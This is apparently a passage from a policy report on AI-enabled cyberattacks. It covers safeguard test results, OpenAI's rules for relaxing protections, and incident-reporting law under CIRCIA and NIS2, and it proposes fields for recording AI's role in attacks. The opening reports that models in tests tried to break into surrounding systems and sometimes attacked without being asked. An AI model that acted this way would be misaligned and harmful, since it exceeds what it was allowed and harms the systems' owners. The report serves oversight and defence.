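OpenAI justified the release with evidence about its safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber requests designed to trick it, compared with 59% for Sol. About one in 12 requests got past this layer of Astra's protection. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face attack, Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. But in AISI's simulation, Astra sometimes attacked without being asked.

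OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk but doesn't specify how much risk may remain, so outsiders can't compare the remaining risk with the downsides of a longer delay. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, as long as this doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk and OpenAI says so publicly. This fits the break-even rule, since a restriction removes less risk when attackers have an alternative. But it also means that a developer with weak safeguards can lead others to weaken theirs.

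### Who has to report an attack

A 2022 US law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), should eventually provide much better data. It will require organisations to report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*). But the requirement can't take effect until CISA issues a final rule.

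CISA proposed the CIRCIA incident reporting rule in April 2024. It missed the legal deadline of October 2025 and a later target of September 2026, then sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. As of 10 November, the review was still pending and only federal civilian agencies had to report (Mascellino 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). The review can take up to 90 days, and the National Law Review expects the rule to take effect in early 2027 (*CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*).

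The proposed CIRCIA rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*, and would require them to preserve records, which a hurried recovery can destroy. The rule would apply to incidents that cause a substantial loss of data or service, a serious effect on safety, a significant disruption of operations or a significant compromise through a third party.

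The rule could still miss some of the most useful cases. The 72 hours begin only when an organisation reasonably believes that an incident has happened, so a company that blames its contractors for a stopped turbine, as the Polish plant's owner did, would not have to report it. Small businesses are exempt unless they meet a criterion for their sector. A failed attempt, such as the password guessing on the gateway at Monterrey, would not require a report by itself, although the theft of data from the office network probably would.

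Companies have objected at CISA's public meetings that the definition is too broad and would send the agency too many trivial reports. Some also worried that a central collection of details about their defences would be valuable to attackers. Both concerns are reasonable, and CISA has invited suggestions for narrowing the contents of reports. The law exempts reports from freedom-of-information requests and prevents regulators from using them to punish a company. These protections should make companies more candid, but forecasters will benefit only if CISA publishes totals.

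In March 2023, the EPA told states to check cybersecurity during routine inspections of water systems. Sabin reports that it withdrew the policy after legal challenges from states and industry groups, so the withdrawal isn't evidence that the threat was small. The inspections would have improved security and shown how many systems had exposed controllers or default passwords, which is the kind of figure the break-even calculation for small towns needs.

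In the EU, the NIS2 directive requires operators of essential services, including energy and drinking water, to give an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. It covers incidents that could cause severe disruption as well as those that did, so it should capture more near misses than CIRCIA. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act adds reporting duties for manufacturers of digital products. Britain's 2018 regulations give operators 72 hours to report an incident, and a bill introduced in November 2025 proposed a first notice within 24 hours.

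### What to record about AI

These duties will produce little evidence about AI unless someone asks about it. CISA introduced a new reporting form on 9 November. Mascellino writes that it covers whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider, and describes the attacker's actions using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of such behaviour. He mentions no question about AI. The catalogue's terms can describe password guessing, but not whether a person or a model selected that action.

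Public databases have the same weakness. The OECD entry on Monterrey names Claude and GPT and lists their tasks as reasoning and content generation. It doesn't record who chose the industrial gateway as a target or whether a person approved the attempt. The page marks its summary and the reasons for its classification as AI-generated, and those reasons rely on a news article. An attack in which a person approved every command could have a nearly identical entry.

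A more useful report would record these facts:

| Fact to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Whether investigators confirmed AI use, suspected it, looked and found no sign of it, or didn't look | A blank answer could otherwise pass for "no AI" |
| The kind of evidence, such as provider logs, transcripts, model calls in malware or the style of the code | Readers can judge how strong the finding is |
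| The model and version, where it ran and which safeguards were on | It shows who may hold logs, and whether a restriction could have helped |
| Who set the goal, chose the target and approved the command that changed the process | It separates AI-assisted, AI-executed and AI-initiated attacks |
| What access the AI already had legitimately | It helps to distinguish an accident from an attack |
| The deepest system reached and any physical effect, with times from the controller's records | It links the AI's actions to what happened in the plant |
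| What stopped the attack | It helps to estimate how much risk each precaution removes |

A small utility can't answer most of these questions within 72 hours while it is trying to restart its pumps. The first report could cover only whether anyone suspects AI was involved and whether staff have saved the logs. The utility could answer the rest in the supplementary reports that CIRCIA already provides for.

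Victims who never learn what role AI played in an attack should still report the internet addresses and exact times of the attacker's connections, so that an AI company can search its records for a match. If the company finds none, the victim's report should say that AI's role is unknown.
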